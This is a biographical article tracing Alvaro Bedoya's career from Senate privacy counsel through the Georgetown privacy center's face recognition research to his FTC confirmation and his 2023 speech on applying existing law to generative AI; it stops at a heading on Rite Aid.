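# Alvaro Bedoya: a professional biography, from Senate privacy counsel to Federal Trade Commissioner

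## Education, early legal work and the Senate privacy subcommittee, 1999–2014

Alvaro Bedoya is a Peruvian-born American lawyer who has spent most of his career on privacy and consumer protection. He worked for Senator Al Franken of Minnesota from 2009 to 2014 and became the first chief counsel of the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology and the Law. In 2014 he founded the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law, which studies surveillance. President Joe Biden nominated him to the Federal Trade Commission in 2021, and he took office in May 2022. President Donald Trump fired him in March 2025. Bedoya contested the firing in court and resigned that June.

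The FTC enforces US consumer protection law and shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department. Its main legal tool is a broad ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Five commissioners run it, each serving a seven-year term. The president nominates them and the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party, as The Hoya, Georgetown University's student newspaper, explained when Biden chose Bedoya. By statute, a president could dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, until the Supreme Court ended that protection in June 2026.

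Face recognition recurs throughout Bedoya's work. The software compares an image of a face with stored images, either to confirm that people are who they claim to be or to identify an unknown person. Identifying someone this way doesn't require their cooperation, and they may never learn that the search took place.

### Schooling and first jobs

Bedoya's early research was on forced labor. He listed his schools and jobs in a Senate Commerce Committee questionnaire, printed in *Nominations to the Federal Communications Commission, the Federal Trade Commission* (2023), the record of his November 2021 confirmation hearing. He entered Harvard College in 1999 and graduated summa cum laude in Social Studies in 2003. A fellowship had paid for a summer internship at the Migrant Farmworker Justice Project in Belle Glade, Florida. From October 2003 to June 2004 he did research for the International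 Labour Office in Geneva, in its program against forced labor. He wrote three working papers for the office with Eduardo Bedoya Garland, all dated 2005. Two covered Bolivia and the Chaco region of Paraguay and dealt with debt bondage, in which a debt ties workers to an employer. The third covered forced labor in logging in the Peruvian Amazon.

Bedoya attended Yale Law School from 2004 to 2007 and published a student note in the *Yale Law Journal* on how the voting rights case *Georgia v. Ashcroft* affected Latinos. In the summer of 2005 he clerked at the NAACP Legal Defense Fund. The next summer he split his time between Senator Edward Kennedy's immigration subcommittee and the New York office of the law firm WilmerHale. After graduating, he worked as an associate at WilmerHale in Washington from September 2007 to July 2009.

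### Counsel to Franken

Bedoya went to work for Franken as counsel in July 2009, the month he left the firm. He became Franken's chief counsel in June 2010. When Senator Patrick Leahy, who chaired the Judiciary Committee, created the privacy subcommittee and put Franken in charge of it, Bedoya became its chief counsel. He held that post from January 2011 to August 2014 and managed a staff of three.

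A chief counsel in the Senate plans hearings, finds witnesses, drafts bills and letters, and negotiates wording with other senators' staff. The senator then signs the letters, introduces the bills and asks the questions. Bedoya's share of the subcommittee's work is therefore hard to measure. The public record documents what Franken did, but much of its information about Bedoya comes from Bedoya himself or from people who wanted him confirmed. David Vladeck, a former director of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, told The Hoya that Bedoya had earned a reputation at the agency "for rigor, fairness, and candor". Vladeck was well placed to know, though by then he was also a Georgetown colleague who had written regulatory comments with Bedoya.

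### The hearing on phone location data

The privacy subcommittee held its first hearing on May 10, 2011, about the location data that phones and tablets collect. The Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Protecting Mobile Privacy* (2011), lists Bedoya as Democratic chief counsel. In December 2010, a *Wall Street Journal* investigation of 101 popular phone apps had found that 47 sent the phone's location to other companies, mostly without the user's consent. Three weeks before the hearing, security researchers discovered that iPhones and iPads were logging their users' locations up to a hundred times a day and copying the log to every computer they synced with. Franken wrote to Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, on April 20. Apple and Google sent witnesses to the hearing.

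Franken argued that American privacy law had developed out of fear of the government, while personal data had moved to companies that the Fourth Amendment does not bind. In an exchange with Franken, Jason Weinstein of the Justice Department said that the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 tightly restricted what phone and internet providers could give the government but put virtually no limit on what they could give anyone else. A company outside the act's definitions could share a customer's location with anyone. Weinstein also knew of no law that required a company to secure such data in any particular way.

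The FTC could fill only part of this gap. Jessica Rich, a deputy director of its consumer protection bureau, testified that the agency advised companies to get express consent before collecting four especially sensitive kinds of data, including precise location. To bring a case, however, the agency had to show that a company had acted unfairly or deceptively. Rich said the agency had taken no position on new legislation. Senator Tom Coburn, the senior Republican, wanted to know much more before deciding what to change.

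Technology Liberation Front's *Privacy Not a Focus of Senate Mobile Privacy Hearing* (2011), a blog post published on the day of the hearing, called it "remarkably scattered" and complained that the Justice Department had used a privacy hearing to ask for more surveillance. The transcript partly supports the complaint. Weinstein told the senators that many wireless companies did not keep the records investigators needed to trace an internet address to a suspect's phone, and he raised the case for requiring companies to keep data longer.

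In 2021, Bedoya told the Senate Commerce Committee that his work "really began" after the subcommittee announced the hearing, when one of the first messages it received came from the Minnesota Coalition for Battered Women. The coalition reported that women were arriving at shelters with spyware hidden on their phones, which abusers were using to track them. Bedoya said he had since tried to think about privacy less in terms of data and more in terms of people and the harm done to them.

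Sources from 2011 confirm the contact but differ on a minor point of timing. Franken told the hearing that the coalition was the first group to reach his office after he wrote to Apple. MPR News' *Apple and Google in the spotlight during Franken hearings* (2011) places the call after the hearings were announced, as Bedoya does. The coalition also joined the National Network to End Domestic Violence (2011) in written testimony for the hearing. Bedoya is the only source for the call's effect on his thinking, although the subcommittee's work over the next three years fits his account well.

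### Stalking apps and the location bill

A stalking app is software that someone secretly installs on another person's phone to track their location or messages. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Franken*, Franken (2014) retold one woman's experience from the Minnesota testimony. She had gone for help to a domestic violence program in a county building, and within five minutes her abuser texted to ask why she was there. An advocate took her to the courthouse to seek a restraining order. As soon as she filed for it, her abuser texted again to ask whether the order was against him. He had been tracking her location through an app on her phone.

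In October 2011 Franken and Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, led a group of senators in writing to the FTC and the Justice Department about such apps. *Senators question legality of mobile phone apps* (2011), a notice from the privacy trade association IAPP, reports that they asked the agencies to determine whether the apps were legal and, if not, to prosecute the developers and marketers. Seven more senators signed the letter, including the Republicans John Cornyn and Lindsey Graham, according to The Hill's *Senators call for an investigation of ‘stalking apps’*. The letter is the best documented part of Bedoya's claim to have worked across party lines on the problem, because he named the same three Republicans' offices in 2021.

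In their letter, the senators put the number of GPS stalking victims at 26,000 a year, a figure from Justice Department data for 2006. Nicks (2014) pointed out in the *Time* article *The Bill To Ban Stalking Apps Would Ban More Than Stalking Apps* that only about 6 percent of cell phones sold that year were smartphones. Many of the victims may have had a tracking device under the car and no spyware on their phones. The figure could therefore overstate the role of apps in 2006, and it does not show how common they had become by 2011.

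Franken responded by introducing the Location Privacy Protection Act on June 16, 2011, five weeks after the hearing. The bill would have barred companies from collecting a device's location, or disclosing it to other private parties, without the user's express authorization. LegiScan's *US SB1223*, a bill-tracking page, lists exceptions for parents locating a minor child, emergency services and law enforcement requests, among others. A company that meant its collection of location data to go unnoticed would have had to tell the user within seven days. The federal government, the states and injured individuals could have sued. The bill would also have made it an offense for a company to knowingly disclose someone's location in aid of domestic violence or stalking.

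The Judiciary Committee approved an amended version of the bill in December 2012, when that Congress had only weeks left, and it died without a floor vote. In March 2014, Franken introduced a new version that prohibited making, running or selling an app designed for stalking, and let police seize the proceeds. It also made concessions to business. Apps would have had to disclose only the categories of companies that received location data, rather than the companies' names, as the earlier bill had required, and damages for negligent violations were capped at $1 million.

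Advertisers still objected. Sarah Hudgins of their trade group, the Interactive Advertising Bureau, told Nicks that the group would happily support a ban on stalking apps, but that the measure was "sort of two bills in one". At the subcommittee's hearing on June 4, 2014, Rob Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, made the same distinction. ITIF's *Location Privacy Protection Act of 2014* (2014) summarizes his testimony that the provisions against stalking were important but that limits on commercial use of location data would stifle innovation. In his opening statement, Franken had defended the consent rules as built on existing industry best practice and said that popular apps were disclosing users' locations without permission, in most cases legally.

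ProPublica's *S.2171* records no action on the bill after that hearing. Franken reintroduced it in November 2015, and LegiScan's *Votes* page for that version shows that it also died in committee. Judging by what opponents of Franken's bill said, one confined to stalking apps would have faced much less resistance from business and might have passed, but it would not have closed the gap in the law that Weinstein had described. Franken's office saw stalking and data sharing by apps as parts of one problem, people's loss of control over who knows where they are. Addressing both in one bill gave advertisers a reason to oppose both.

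### The StealthGenie prosecution

While the bill stalled, prosecutors used existing law against at least some of these apps. In September 2014 a federal grand jury in Virginia indicted Hammad Akbar, chief executive of a company in Lahore, Pakistan, that sold an app called StealthGenie. A buyer needed the victim's phone for only a few minutes to install it. The buyer could then listen to calls, read email and text messages, and switch on the phone to hear conversations within 15 feet, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Pakistani Man Indicted for Selling 'StealthGenie' Spyware App*. The company's business plan named suspicious spouses and partners as its target market. The department called this the first criminal case over the advertising and sale of spyware for mobile devices.

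Akbar pleaded guilty that November. He was fined $500,000 and, according to VOA, the US-funded broadcaster, had to forfeit the app's source code to the government. A judge later shut the app down permanently. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Virginia, in *Federal Court Shuts Down Spyware Product Permanently*, identified the law behind the case as a ban on making, selling or possessing devices whose primary purpose is to intercept communications secretly. Three months before the indictment, Franken had complained that selling a stalking app was "not clearly illegal". The case showed that it could be illegal if the app captured calls and messages. An app that reported only a phone's location would have been harder to prosecute under a law about intercepted communications, but Franken's bill would have covered it.

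Bedoya told the Senate Commerce Committee in 2021 that the senators' coalition had successfully pressed the Justice Department to bring "one of its first major prosecutions" of a stalking-app developer. He did not name the case, but StealthGenie fits. In a letter supporting his nomination, New America's Open Technology Institute (2021) made the stronger claim that his work with Grassley's office "led to the first federal prosecution" of such a developer. Nine senators did ask for prosecutions, but the first came almost three years later, a month after Bedoya had left the Senate. In its announcement, the department credited the FBI and its own prosecutors and did not mention the senators. Agencies seldom credit outside pressure, so the omission proves little, and the causal claim remains plausible but unconfirmed.

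### Face recognition and surveillance transparency

The subcommittee held a hearing on face recognition on July 18, 2012. According to a notice from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, the witnesses included officials from the FTC and the FBI, Facebook's privacy manager, and one of the foundation's lawyers. Franken called for tight rules on the software and described its legal implications as murky, according to EDUCAUSE's *What Facial Recognition Technology Means for Privacy and Civil Liberties* (2012). One worry was that companies could link a face to the other data they were collecting about the same person. Commissioner J. Thomas Rosch dissented from parts of the Federal Trade Commission's written testimony, *What Facial Recognition Technology Means for Privacy and Civil Liberties* (2012), according to a note in it.

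New America's Open Technology Institute credits Bedoya with organizing this hearing, which was part of his job as chief counsel, and calls it the first in Congress on face recognition. Bedoya described his role more cautiously, saying he had helped run "some of the first major oversight hearings" into technology giants that were logging people's movements and scanning their faces.

His last large project in the Senate concerned government surveillance. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, leaked documents showing that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Secrecy rules kept companies from saying how many national security demands they received, so the public could not judge the scale of the programs. Franken worked on a remedy with Dean Heller, a Nevada Republican, and transparency provisions became part of the USA FREEDOM Act, the surveillance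 reform law. The act lets companies publish the number of demands they have received, but only in ranges such as 0 to 499. It also requires the government to publish yearly counts of several kinds of surveillance order, with estimates of how many people they targeted.

In the résumé he gave the Senate in 2021, Bedoya called himself the "lead staff drafter" of those provisions. In his testimony, he said he had helped negotiate the law. The Hoya reported only that he had helped draft parts of it. Congress passed the act in June 2015, ten months after he had left for Georgetown, so he may well have written early versions of the provisions, but other staff settled the final text.

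## The Georgetown privacy center and its research on face recognition, 2014–2022

Bedoya opened the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law in August 2014, the month he left the Senate. He was its executive director until July 2018, then its founding director and a visiting professor of law. In his résumé, he called it a think tank on the "disparate impact of surveillance", meaning that surveillance burdens some groups more than others. By 2021 he had expanded its budget from $250,000 to $1.2 million and its staff from one to eight, and had led work on more than $5 million in grants.

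The focus on unequal effects came from a gap Bedoya saw in Washington's policy debate after the Snowden leaks. Experts there discussed government spying and aggressive policing in minority neighborhoods as if they were largely unrelated, according to The Intercept's *Surveillance Debate Gets a Needed Dose of Racial Perspective* (2016). In April 2016, Bedoya and Paul Butler, a Georgetown law professor, held The Color of Surveillance, a conference on government monitoring of African Americans. The program ran from eighteenth-century lantern laws, which forced enslaved people to carry a light at night, to the present, including the monitoring of Black Lives Matter activists.

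### The 2015 walkout

By then the center had already taken part in a public dispute over commercial face recognition, the subject of the Senate hearing Bedoya had worked on in 2012. In February 2014 the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) brought companies and privacy advocates together to write a voluntary code of conduct. On June 16, 2015, all the advocates who had taken part throughout announced they were leaving, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Statement of Privacy Advocates Withdrawing from NTIA Negotiations* (2015). The nine groups included the Georgetown center, the American Civil Liberties Union and the EFF. Bedoya counted 11 meetings and about 40 hours of work, according to domain-b's *Nine privacy groups to withdraw from talks over facial recognition* (2015).

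The advocates wanted companies to get people's permission before adding them to a face recognition database. When that failed, they sought agreement on a much narrower case, that an unknown company should need consent to track a person walking down a public street and identify them by name. That also failed, as Lever reported in *Privacy groups quit US talks on facial recognition tech* (2015). In a statement that Boing Boing (2015) quoted, Bedoya said industry associations wanted companies to be able to use the software on people "whenever they want — no matter what you say".

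The NTIA said it was disappointed, but that many participants wanted to continue and were forming a working group on the hardest privacy questions. NetChoice, an e-commerce trade association, told Lever that it hoped the advocates would return. It expected consensus on transparency, notice, data security and people's control over who else received their face data. Its list did not include consent to being identified, the point on which the talks had broken down. The advocates lost their say in the code's wording by leaving, but they gave up no legal protection, because the code was to be voluntary.

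### The Perpetual Line-Up

The public knew very little about which state and local police agencies had face recognition or how they used it. *The Perpetual Line-Up* (Garvie, Bedoya and Frankle, 2016) presented the results of a year-long investigation into these questions. Clare Garvie was an associate at the center, and Jonathan Frankle was its staff technologist.

The team sent public records requests to more than 100 law enforcement agencies. Ninety replied with documents or a substantive answer, and the documents ran to more than 15,000 pages. At least 52 agencies had used or acquired face recognition, though eight had since given it up. The team also conducted dozens of interviews, visited two agencies with advanced systems and surveyed the law in all fifty states. The New York Police Department acknowledged using face recognition but denied the records request entirely. Los Angeles police,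 who had repeatedly announced face recognition projects, said they had no relevant records.

News coverage focused on the finding that half of American adults were in a police face recognition network. The authors identified 26 states where law enforcement could run or request face recognition searches of driver's license and ID photos. They drew on their records requests, press reports they could verify and a May 2016 report by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office, which showed that 16 states gave the FBI such access. In 2014 the 26 states had 117,673,662 licensed drivers aged 18 or over, equal to 48 percent of the country's 245,273,438 adults. Newspapers had named four more states that the authors couldn't confirm, and adding those would have brought the share to 53 percent.

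That number counts people whose photos police could search, whether or not anyone ever looked for a match. It is probably too low, since it leaves out people in the other states whose mug shots were in a searchable database. New America's *Civil Rights Concerns Regarding Law Enforcement Use of Face Recognition Technology* later put the count at potentially more than 133 million people, with at least 31 states giving police access to license photos.

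Garvie and her colleagues objected above all that the FBI, by searching driver's license photos, had for the first time built a biometric network made up mostly of law-abiding people. Its fingerprint and DNA databases had come mainly or entirely from arrests and criminal investigations. Sheriff Bob Gualtieri of Pinellas County, Florida, defended the practice, saying that "driving is a privilege". Garvie and her colleagues replied that people in rural states, or in states that require ID to vote, might not see a license as a choice. Users of Gualtieri's system ran about 8,000 searches a month and did not need reasonable suspicion of a crime. Gualtieri said "No, not really" when asked whether his office audited searches for misuse.

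*The Perpetual Line-Up* sought to separate police uses of face recognition by risk rather than ban the technology. It called police use inevitable and its benefits real, citing the case of Neil Stammer, a fugitive for 14 years until a State Department official ran FBI wanted posters through software meant to catch passport fraud and found him in Nepal. The report rated comparing the face of someone an officer had lawfully stopped with a set of mug shots as moderate risk, and running the same search against the photos of every driver in the state as high risk. It put continuous scanning of passers-by on live video in the highest risk category. At least five major police departments claimed to do this, had bought technology that could, or had expressed interest in buying it.

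### Accuracy, bias and the proposed law

Police face recognition software converts a face into measurements, scores their similarity to those of stored faces and returns a list of candidates. A person then decides whether any of them is the right one. Garvie and colleagues found weaknesses in both steps. Only two agencies had made their purchase depend on accuracy tests or thresholds. One vendor, FaceFirst, advertised 95 percent accuracy but disclaimed liability in its San Diego contract for falling short of that figure. In research the report cited, people without specialized training judged matches wrongly half the time, yet only eight of the systems used trained specialists to narrow down the candidates.

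Their evidence on racial bias was thinner, and they worded it carefully. A study with an FBI co-author suggested that face recognition might be less accurate for Black people, women and people aged 18 to 30. No independent body regularly tested for such differences, and two major vendors admitted in interviews that they didn't either. A second argument about race holds even if the software is equally accurate for everyone. Police arrest Black Americans at disproportionately high rates, so mug shot databases are likely to overrepresent them, and a search can only return people who are in the database.

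The authors also drafted a model act for Congress or a state legislature. They wanted regulation comparable to the Wiretap Act, the federal law that limits when police may listen to phone calls. Their main recommendations were these:

- Police would need reasonable suspicion of a crime before any search, and could run after-the-fact investigative searches only for felonies.
- Mug shots would be the default database, and agencies would periodically remove innocent people from it.
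- Searching license photos would take a court order, probable cause and a serious crime, with an exception for identity theft and fraud.
- Police could scan live video only as a last resort in life-threatening emergencies, under an order limiting the place and time.
- Tracking people for their politics, religion, race or ethnicity would be illegal.

With a judge's approval, these rules would have allowed the Stammer search, in which a tool for detecting passport fraud was used on a man wanted for kidnapping. They would have ended routine searches of license photos. Investigators would probably have lost fairly little, since 210 of the FBI's 36,420 searches of state databases between 2011 and 2015 produced likely candidates.

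### Congress, NIST and the states

Dozens of civil rights groups received the report in advance and signed a letter describing safeguards on police face recognition as "virtually nonexistent", according to The Intercept's *Study Lack of Face Recognition Oversight Threatens Privacy of Millions* (2016). Franken and Jason Chaffetz, the Utah Republican who chaired the House Oversight Committee, also called for reform.

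Bedoya testified before Chaffetz's committee on March 22, 2017. According to Truthdig's *Do the FBI and Department of Justice Want a Photo of Every American*, he said the FBI could use its system on the basis of mere allegations. IAPP's *FBI facial recognition in spotlight at House oversight hearing* reported that he also pointed out that Congress had passed the Driver's Privacy Protection Act, the federal law on license records, nearly a decade before the use of face recognition. Members of both parties were critical. Paul Mitchell, a Michigan Republican, called it "appalling" that renewing a license could expose his face to police searches, and Gerald Connolly, a Virginia Democrat, told the FBI it was on "very shaky legal ground".

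Kimberly Del Greco, the FBI's witness, replied that the bureau's database held only criminal mug shots. "That's not true," Chaffetz said, in an exchange reprinted in *FBI face recognition system unfettered* (2017). They disagreed partly over which photos counted. The FBI's own database did consist mostly of mug shots, but an FBI unit could also run or request searches across a network of 411.9 million photos, most of which belonged to states and other federal agencies. Del Greco also defended the bureau's audits as a way to catch misuse, according to Biometric Update's *Committee reviews U.S. law enforcement's use of facial recognition technology*. Garvie and colleagues had written that the FBI had never audited the use of its face recognition system, despite assuring Congress that it would.

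The committee adopted the one-in-two figure in its published takeaways. According to a copy in Media Alliance's *DC Oversight Hearing on Facial Recognition Software* (2017), the committee also stated that the software misidentified women and African Americans more often, although Bedoya and his co-authors had said only that it might.

Stronger evidence came in December 2019, when the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that tests face recognition algorithms, published a large study of demographic differences. It found that many algorithms produced more false matches for Black and Asian faces than for white ones, though the size of the gap varied widely among algorithms. Bedoya said in his résumé that his report had led to this study, and Georgetown Law (2021) said the same when Biden nominated him. The report had asked NIST for regular tests of this kind,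 so some influence is likely, but by 2019 other researchers were also raising the same issue.

Bedoya also claimed that 17 of the 22 face recognition laws passed since the report used its legislative language. He is the only source for that count. The borrowed language could be anything from a definition to a warrant requirement, so the count is better evidence that legislators read the model act than that they adopted its limits. The report made the front page of the *Baltimore Sun*, and a Maryland legislator introduced a bill to regulate the technology, according to Georgetown Law's *The Perpetual Line-Up*. Some places went further than Bedoya and his co-authors had asked, including San Francisco, which in 2019 banned its city agencies from using face recognition.

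The best algorithms now make very few errors on clear photographs, but they are less accurate on poor images, and error rates still differ between demographic groups. Congress has not passed a comprehensive law on police face recognition, so the rules in 2026 depend largely on the state or city.

### Airport face scans

The center's next large report on face recognition, *Not Ready for Takeoff* (2017) by Rudolph, Moy and Bedoya, covered a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) plan to spend more than $1 billion on scanning travelers' faces as they left the country. When the report came out that December, the scans were running at nine airports, including Boston's. A camera at the gate compared each traveler's face with a DHS database and flagged as many as 1 in 25 travelers for further checks, according to the summary in beSpacific's *Face Scans at Airport Departure Gates*.

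Georgetown Law's *Not Ready for Takeoff* raised at least as much concern about the opposite error, accepting an impostor. The scans were mainly supposed to catch people leaving under someone else's identity, but according to the report, the department did not appear to know how well they would do that. Requiring a closer match lets fewer impostors through but stops more genuine travelers. The 1-in-25 figure therefore describes the inconvenience to travelers but cannot show whether the system worked. The report also found no evidence that people were leaving under false identities on a large scale.

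Senators Mike Lee, a Republican, and Ed Markey, a Democrat, asked the department to hold off until it had addressed the legal and privacy concerns, according to Nextgov's *In 9 U.S. Cities, Airport Security Is Now Scanning Your Face* (2017). Customs officials have defended the scans as voluntary and visible to the traveler, and say they delete citizens' photos after 12 hours, TribLive reported. However, when Nextgov's reporter was scanned, the agent did not mention that there was a way to opt out.

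Bedoya credited the report with bringing about Section 1919 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018, which he described as the first federal law to require race and gender bias testing of a federal machine learning system. Airport face scanning continued to spread after the law passed. The Transportation Security Administration now scans faces at many airports and plans to add more, according to The Regulatory Review's *TSA Facial Recognition Raises Traveler Rights Concerns*.

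### Payday loan ads

Bedoya also helped lead a coalition that pressed Google to drop search ads for online payday loans, which are small, short-term loans at very high interest. Google announced in May 2016 that it would. MediaPost's *Biden Taps Privacy Expert Bedoya For FTC* called him instrumental in the decision. The campaign fitted the center's work on privacy because a search for quick cash reveals that someone is short of money, and search ads let lenders reach that person immediately. It got results much faster than the work on face recognition laws because only one company had to agree. For the same reason, the decision did not bind other websites, and Google could reverse it.

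### Immigration and "Privacy as Civil Right"

Bedoya's work increasingly concerned immigrants after 2016. *The Perpetual Line-Up* had already revealed that the sheriff's office in Maricopa County, Arizona, had loaded all of Honduras's driver's licenses and mug shots into its face recognition database. From 2018 to 2020 he directed Georgetown's Federal Legislation Clinic, focusing on the surveillance of immigrants. According to his résumé, he worked with Congress on a clause in the 2019 and 2020 homeland security spending laws that limited how Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) could use interviews with unaccompanied children to choose targets for deportation. In September 2020 *Slate* published his article on ICE's use of data, "The Cruel New Era of Data-Driven Deportation".

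He had set out the general argument behind this work that summer in "Privacy as Civil Right", an essay he first gave as a lecture at the University of New Mexico. Bedoya argued that governments have mostly watched immigrants, religious dissenters, people of color and the poor, and that the common remark that everyone is watched now hides this. He traced the pattern from the English Puritans to the migrant children held at the southern border. In an earlier conversation that EFF quoted, he said that "I have nothing to hide" is another way of saying "I have privilege".

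His conclusion depends on the legal distinction between civil liberties, which protect people from government intrusion, and civil rights, which protect them from discrimination. Li explains this distinction in *Privacy as/and Civil Rights* (2021), which builds on the essay. Lawyers usually class privacy as a civil liberty. Bedoya accepted that but argued that it is also a civil right, because surveillance threatens "vulnerable people fighting for equality" and privacy lets them continue that fight. The 1958 Supreme Court case *NAACP v. Alabama* supports his argument well. Alabama demanded the civil rights group's membership list at a time when members could lose their jobs or their lives if exposed, and the court ruled that the group could keep the list private.

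A serious objection is that equality sometimes requires less privacy. The law professor Anita Allen and Christopher Muhawe, who are sympathetic to Bedoya's aims, give examples in *Is Privacy Really a Civil Right?* (2025). The Civil Rights Act of 1964 made the government gather more personal data, including employees' race, because officials could not prove discrimination without it. One scholar has argued that Black job applicants may be better off when criminal records are open, since employers who can't check a record may use race as a substitute. Even in the Alabama case, Thurgood Marshall, then the NAACP's leading lawyer, at first urged the group to hand over the list.

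Bedoya's own research runs into the same difficulty. Testing whether face recognition fails more often on Black people requires collecting many photographs of them and labeling the photographs by race, and *The Perpetual Line-Up* recommended that NIST build more diverse photo collections for this purpose. His argument is strongest where a government watches people who are challenging it, but weaker as a general rule about data, because the people it aims to protect may need some information about themselves collected to prove unequal treatment. Allen and Muhawe agree that privacy is a civil right in the sense that the law ought to guarantee it. They doubt that calling it one will achieve much without political will, and suggest that advocates might get further by applying existing civil rights laws to privacy harms.

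## Nomination, confirmation and work at the Federal Trade Commission, 2021–2025

Biden nominated Bedoya in September 2021 to the FTC seat of Rohit Chopra, who left the next month to head the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Chopra's departure left the commission split 2–2. Its Democratic chair, Lina Khan, then needed a Republican's support to pass any policy that required a vote, according to Roll Call's *Senate panel deadlocks again over nomination of Bedoya for FTC*. Confirming Bedoya would give Democrats a 3–2 majority.

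### The confirmation fight

Bedoya answered policy questions with little trouble at his hearing on November 17, 2021. He told Senator Kyrsten Sinema that he would rather Congress passed a privacy law but would support FTC rules if it didn't. He told Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, that consumers should be able to defend their privacy in court. He said binding arbitration was a poor substitute because the company often chooses or pays for the forum.

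Dan Sullivan, an Alaska Republican who had attended his party's 2016 convention, raised a tweet Bedoya had shared that year describing it as essentially "a white supremacist rally". Sullivan asked whether Bedoya had the temperament to help run an agency of more than 1,100 people, many of whom would have seen the convention differently. When pressed, Bedoya apologized and said it was not appropriate to describe the entire convention that way. He said that some of his own family supported Trump and that he loved them. He also said that one reason he had spoken out was that Trump's travel ban, which restricted entry from several mostly Muslim countries, had kept his daughter from meeting her great-grandmother.

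Ted Cruz of Texas called Bedoya a "bomb thrower" and read out two tweets about ICE from earlier in 2021. In one, Bedoya had called ICE "an out of control domestic surveillance agency". The other repeated five times that Maryland police had no business working with ICE. Bedoya replied that he did not favor abolishing ICE. He said the second tweet was rhetoric in support of a state bill, backed by a prominent Republican state senator, to require a warrant before the government scanned the faces of seven million Maryland drivers.

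Cruz also asked Bedoya whether he had criticized Biden over detained migrant children, as he had Trump. Bedoya said he believed he had been critical of both parties and cited a 2018 tweet in which he rebuked Steny Hoyer, a Democratic leader in the House. The tweet was weak evidence of even-handedness, because he had rebuked Hoyer for asking Hispanic Democrats to show decorum while Trump's administration was separating families.

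In written answers published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Questions for the Record* (2021), Bedoya said there were "many instances" in which he had said or shared things he now regretted. He said that a commissioner, unlike a private citizen and professor, enforces the law and has to set personal politics aside. He also cited statements of support from the commission's two Republicans, Noah Phillips and Christine Wilson, who would have to work with him if he were confirmed.

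Roger Wicker of Mississippi, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, made the fullest case against Bedoya in a floor speech that the committee reprinted in its *ICYMI*. Wicker argued that the FTC had a tradition of working across party lines and that Bedoya would help end it. He said Bedoya had supported excluding minority-party commissioners from investigative decisions, demanded that several senators resign, and urged Democrats to boycott the 2020 hearings on Amy Coney Barrett's nomination to the Supreme Court. He also repeated that Bedoya had called for eliminating ICE, though Bedoya had told Cruz he did not favor doing so.

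Wicker's other complaint was that Bedoya lacked experience. He said Bedoya's privacy work in the Senate had largely concerned government surveillance, which falls outside the FTC's jurisdiction. That was unfair, because the privacy subcommittee's first hearing dealt with phone companies and apps, and an FTC official testified at it. Wicker had a better point on antitrust. When asked about his antitrust experience, Bedoya could cite advising Franken on the merger of Comcast and NBC, and studying how technology mergers create ever larger pools of personal data. He later said he had spent a good part of the year after his nomination reading antitrust treatises cover to cover.

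The committee tied 14–14 in December 2021. The nomination expired at the end of the year, Biden resubmitted it in January, and the committee tied 14–14 again in March 2022. Democrats then needed a vote of the full Senate to discharge the nomination from the committee, which they won at the end of that month. The Senate confirmed Bedoya 51–50 on May 11, 2022, with Vice President Kamala Harris breaking the tie, which gave Democrats a 3–2 majority on the commission. The National Grocers Association, which represents independent grocers, had written to senators twice in support of him, the second time on the day before the vote, and its members later took a close interest in his antitrust work.

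### Generative AI and existing law

In April 2023, Bedoya gave a speech called "Early Thoughts on Generative AI" to a conference of privacy professionals in Washington. OpenAI had released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on generative AI, which produces text, images or sound in response to a request, about four months earlier. Bedoya was giving his own views, which did not commit the other commissioners.

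Bedoya disputed what he called a "powerful myth" that AI is unregulated. According to MediaPost's *FTC Commissioner Challenges 'Myth' That Artificial Intelligence Is Unregulated*, he said the idea appeals to people because they wonder how "dusty old laws" could apply to mysterious new technologies. He thought it mainly served a small group of companies with no interest in complying. Earlier companies had insisted that they were technology companies, not taxi or hotel companies, and then claimed that local rules could not apply to them.

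Bedoya began his argument with the FTC's own law, which bans unfair or deceptive practices and covers companies that make, sell or use AI. A company that makes false claims about its AI deceives its customers. A company whose AI injures people may be acting unfairly if the injury is substantial, consumers could not reasonably have avoided it and the benefits do not outweigh it. Duball reported in *IAPP GPS 2023* that Bedoya then turned to civil rights law. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects loan applicants from discrimination, and the Fair Housing Act protects renters and home buyers. Liability law also gives injured people a claim. Bedoya said that none of these laws contains an exception for AI.

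Bedoya thought a company could be liable for misleading people into thinking that a chatbot was sentient, even if no expert would have believed it, because consumer protection law depends on how ordinary people understand a product. In his view, the debate about chatbots missed this legal point. Journalists had written excitedly about chatbots that seemed to have feelings, and experts had answered that the systems only imitate human speech.

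He then addressed the defense that nobody can fully explain or predict these systems. An early OpenAI model could translate English into French reasonably well despite having little training material for the task, and other models had learned chess without their makers knowing exactly how. Bedoya asked his audience to imagine Apple selling the iPhone to 100 million people without knowing what it could do, while claiming to be frightened of it. Unpredictability is "rarely a legally cognizable defense", he said, according to Fox News. The FTC had often acted against companies that failed to take reasonable measures against foreseeable risks, and had not been receptive to the excuse that a product was a black box.

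He therefore asked companies that use AI for important eligibility decisions to consider whether they can explain the product and predict its risks. He asked developers to let outside researchers and officials test their models, and called it "a mistake" for OpenAI to have withheld the size, training data and training method of GPT-4, then its newest model. He also asked companies to think carefully before releasing a product whose design may lead people to trust it as they would a friend or take it for a real person, and to consider its effects on mental health, especially among children and teenagers.

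Bedoya said little about longer-term danger. He said, respectfully, that he did not see "the existential threats to our society that others do". But he added that consumer protection agencies had never faced such warnings combined with systems that even their makers could not explain.

Bedoya's central claim was sound, and it answered companies that hoped to escape the law by calling their product new, but it did not show that the law was adequate. Agencies mostly apply these statutes after someone has been hurt, and a duty to prevent foreseeable risks is hardest to enforce when a system does something nobody foresaw. Bedoya's best reply is that a company releasing a system it cannot predict can at least foresee surprises, and can test for them or limit the system's use. In his speech, he left it to later cases to decide how much testing would be enough.

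### Rite Aid

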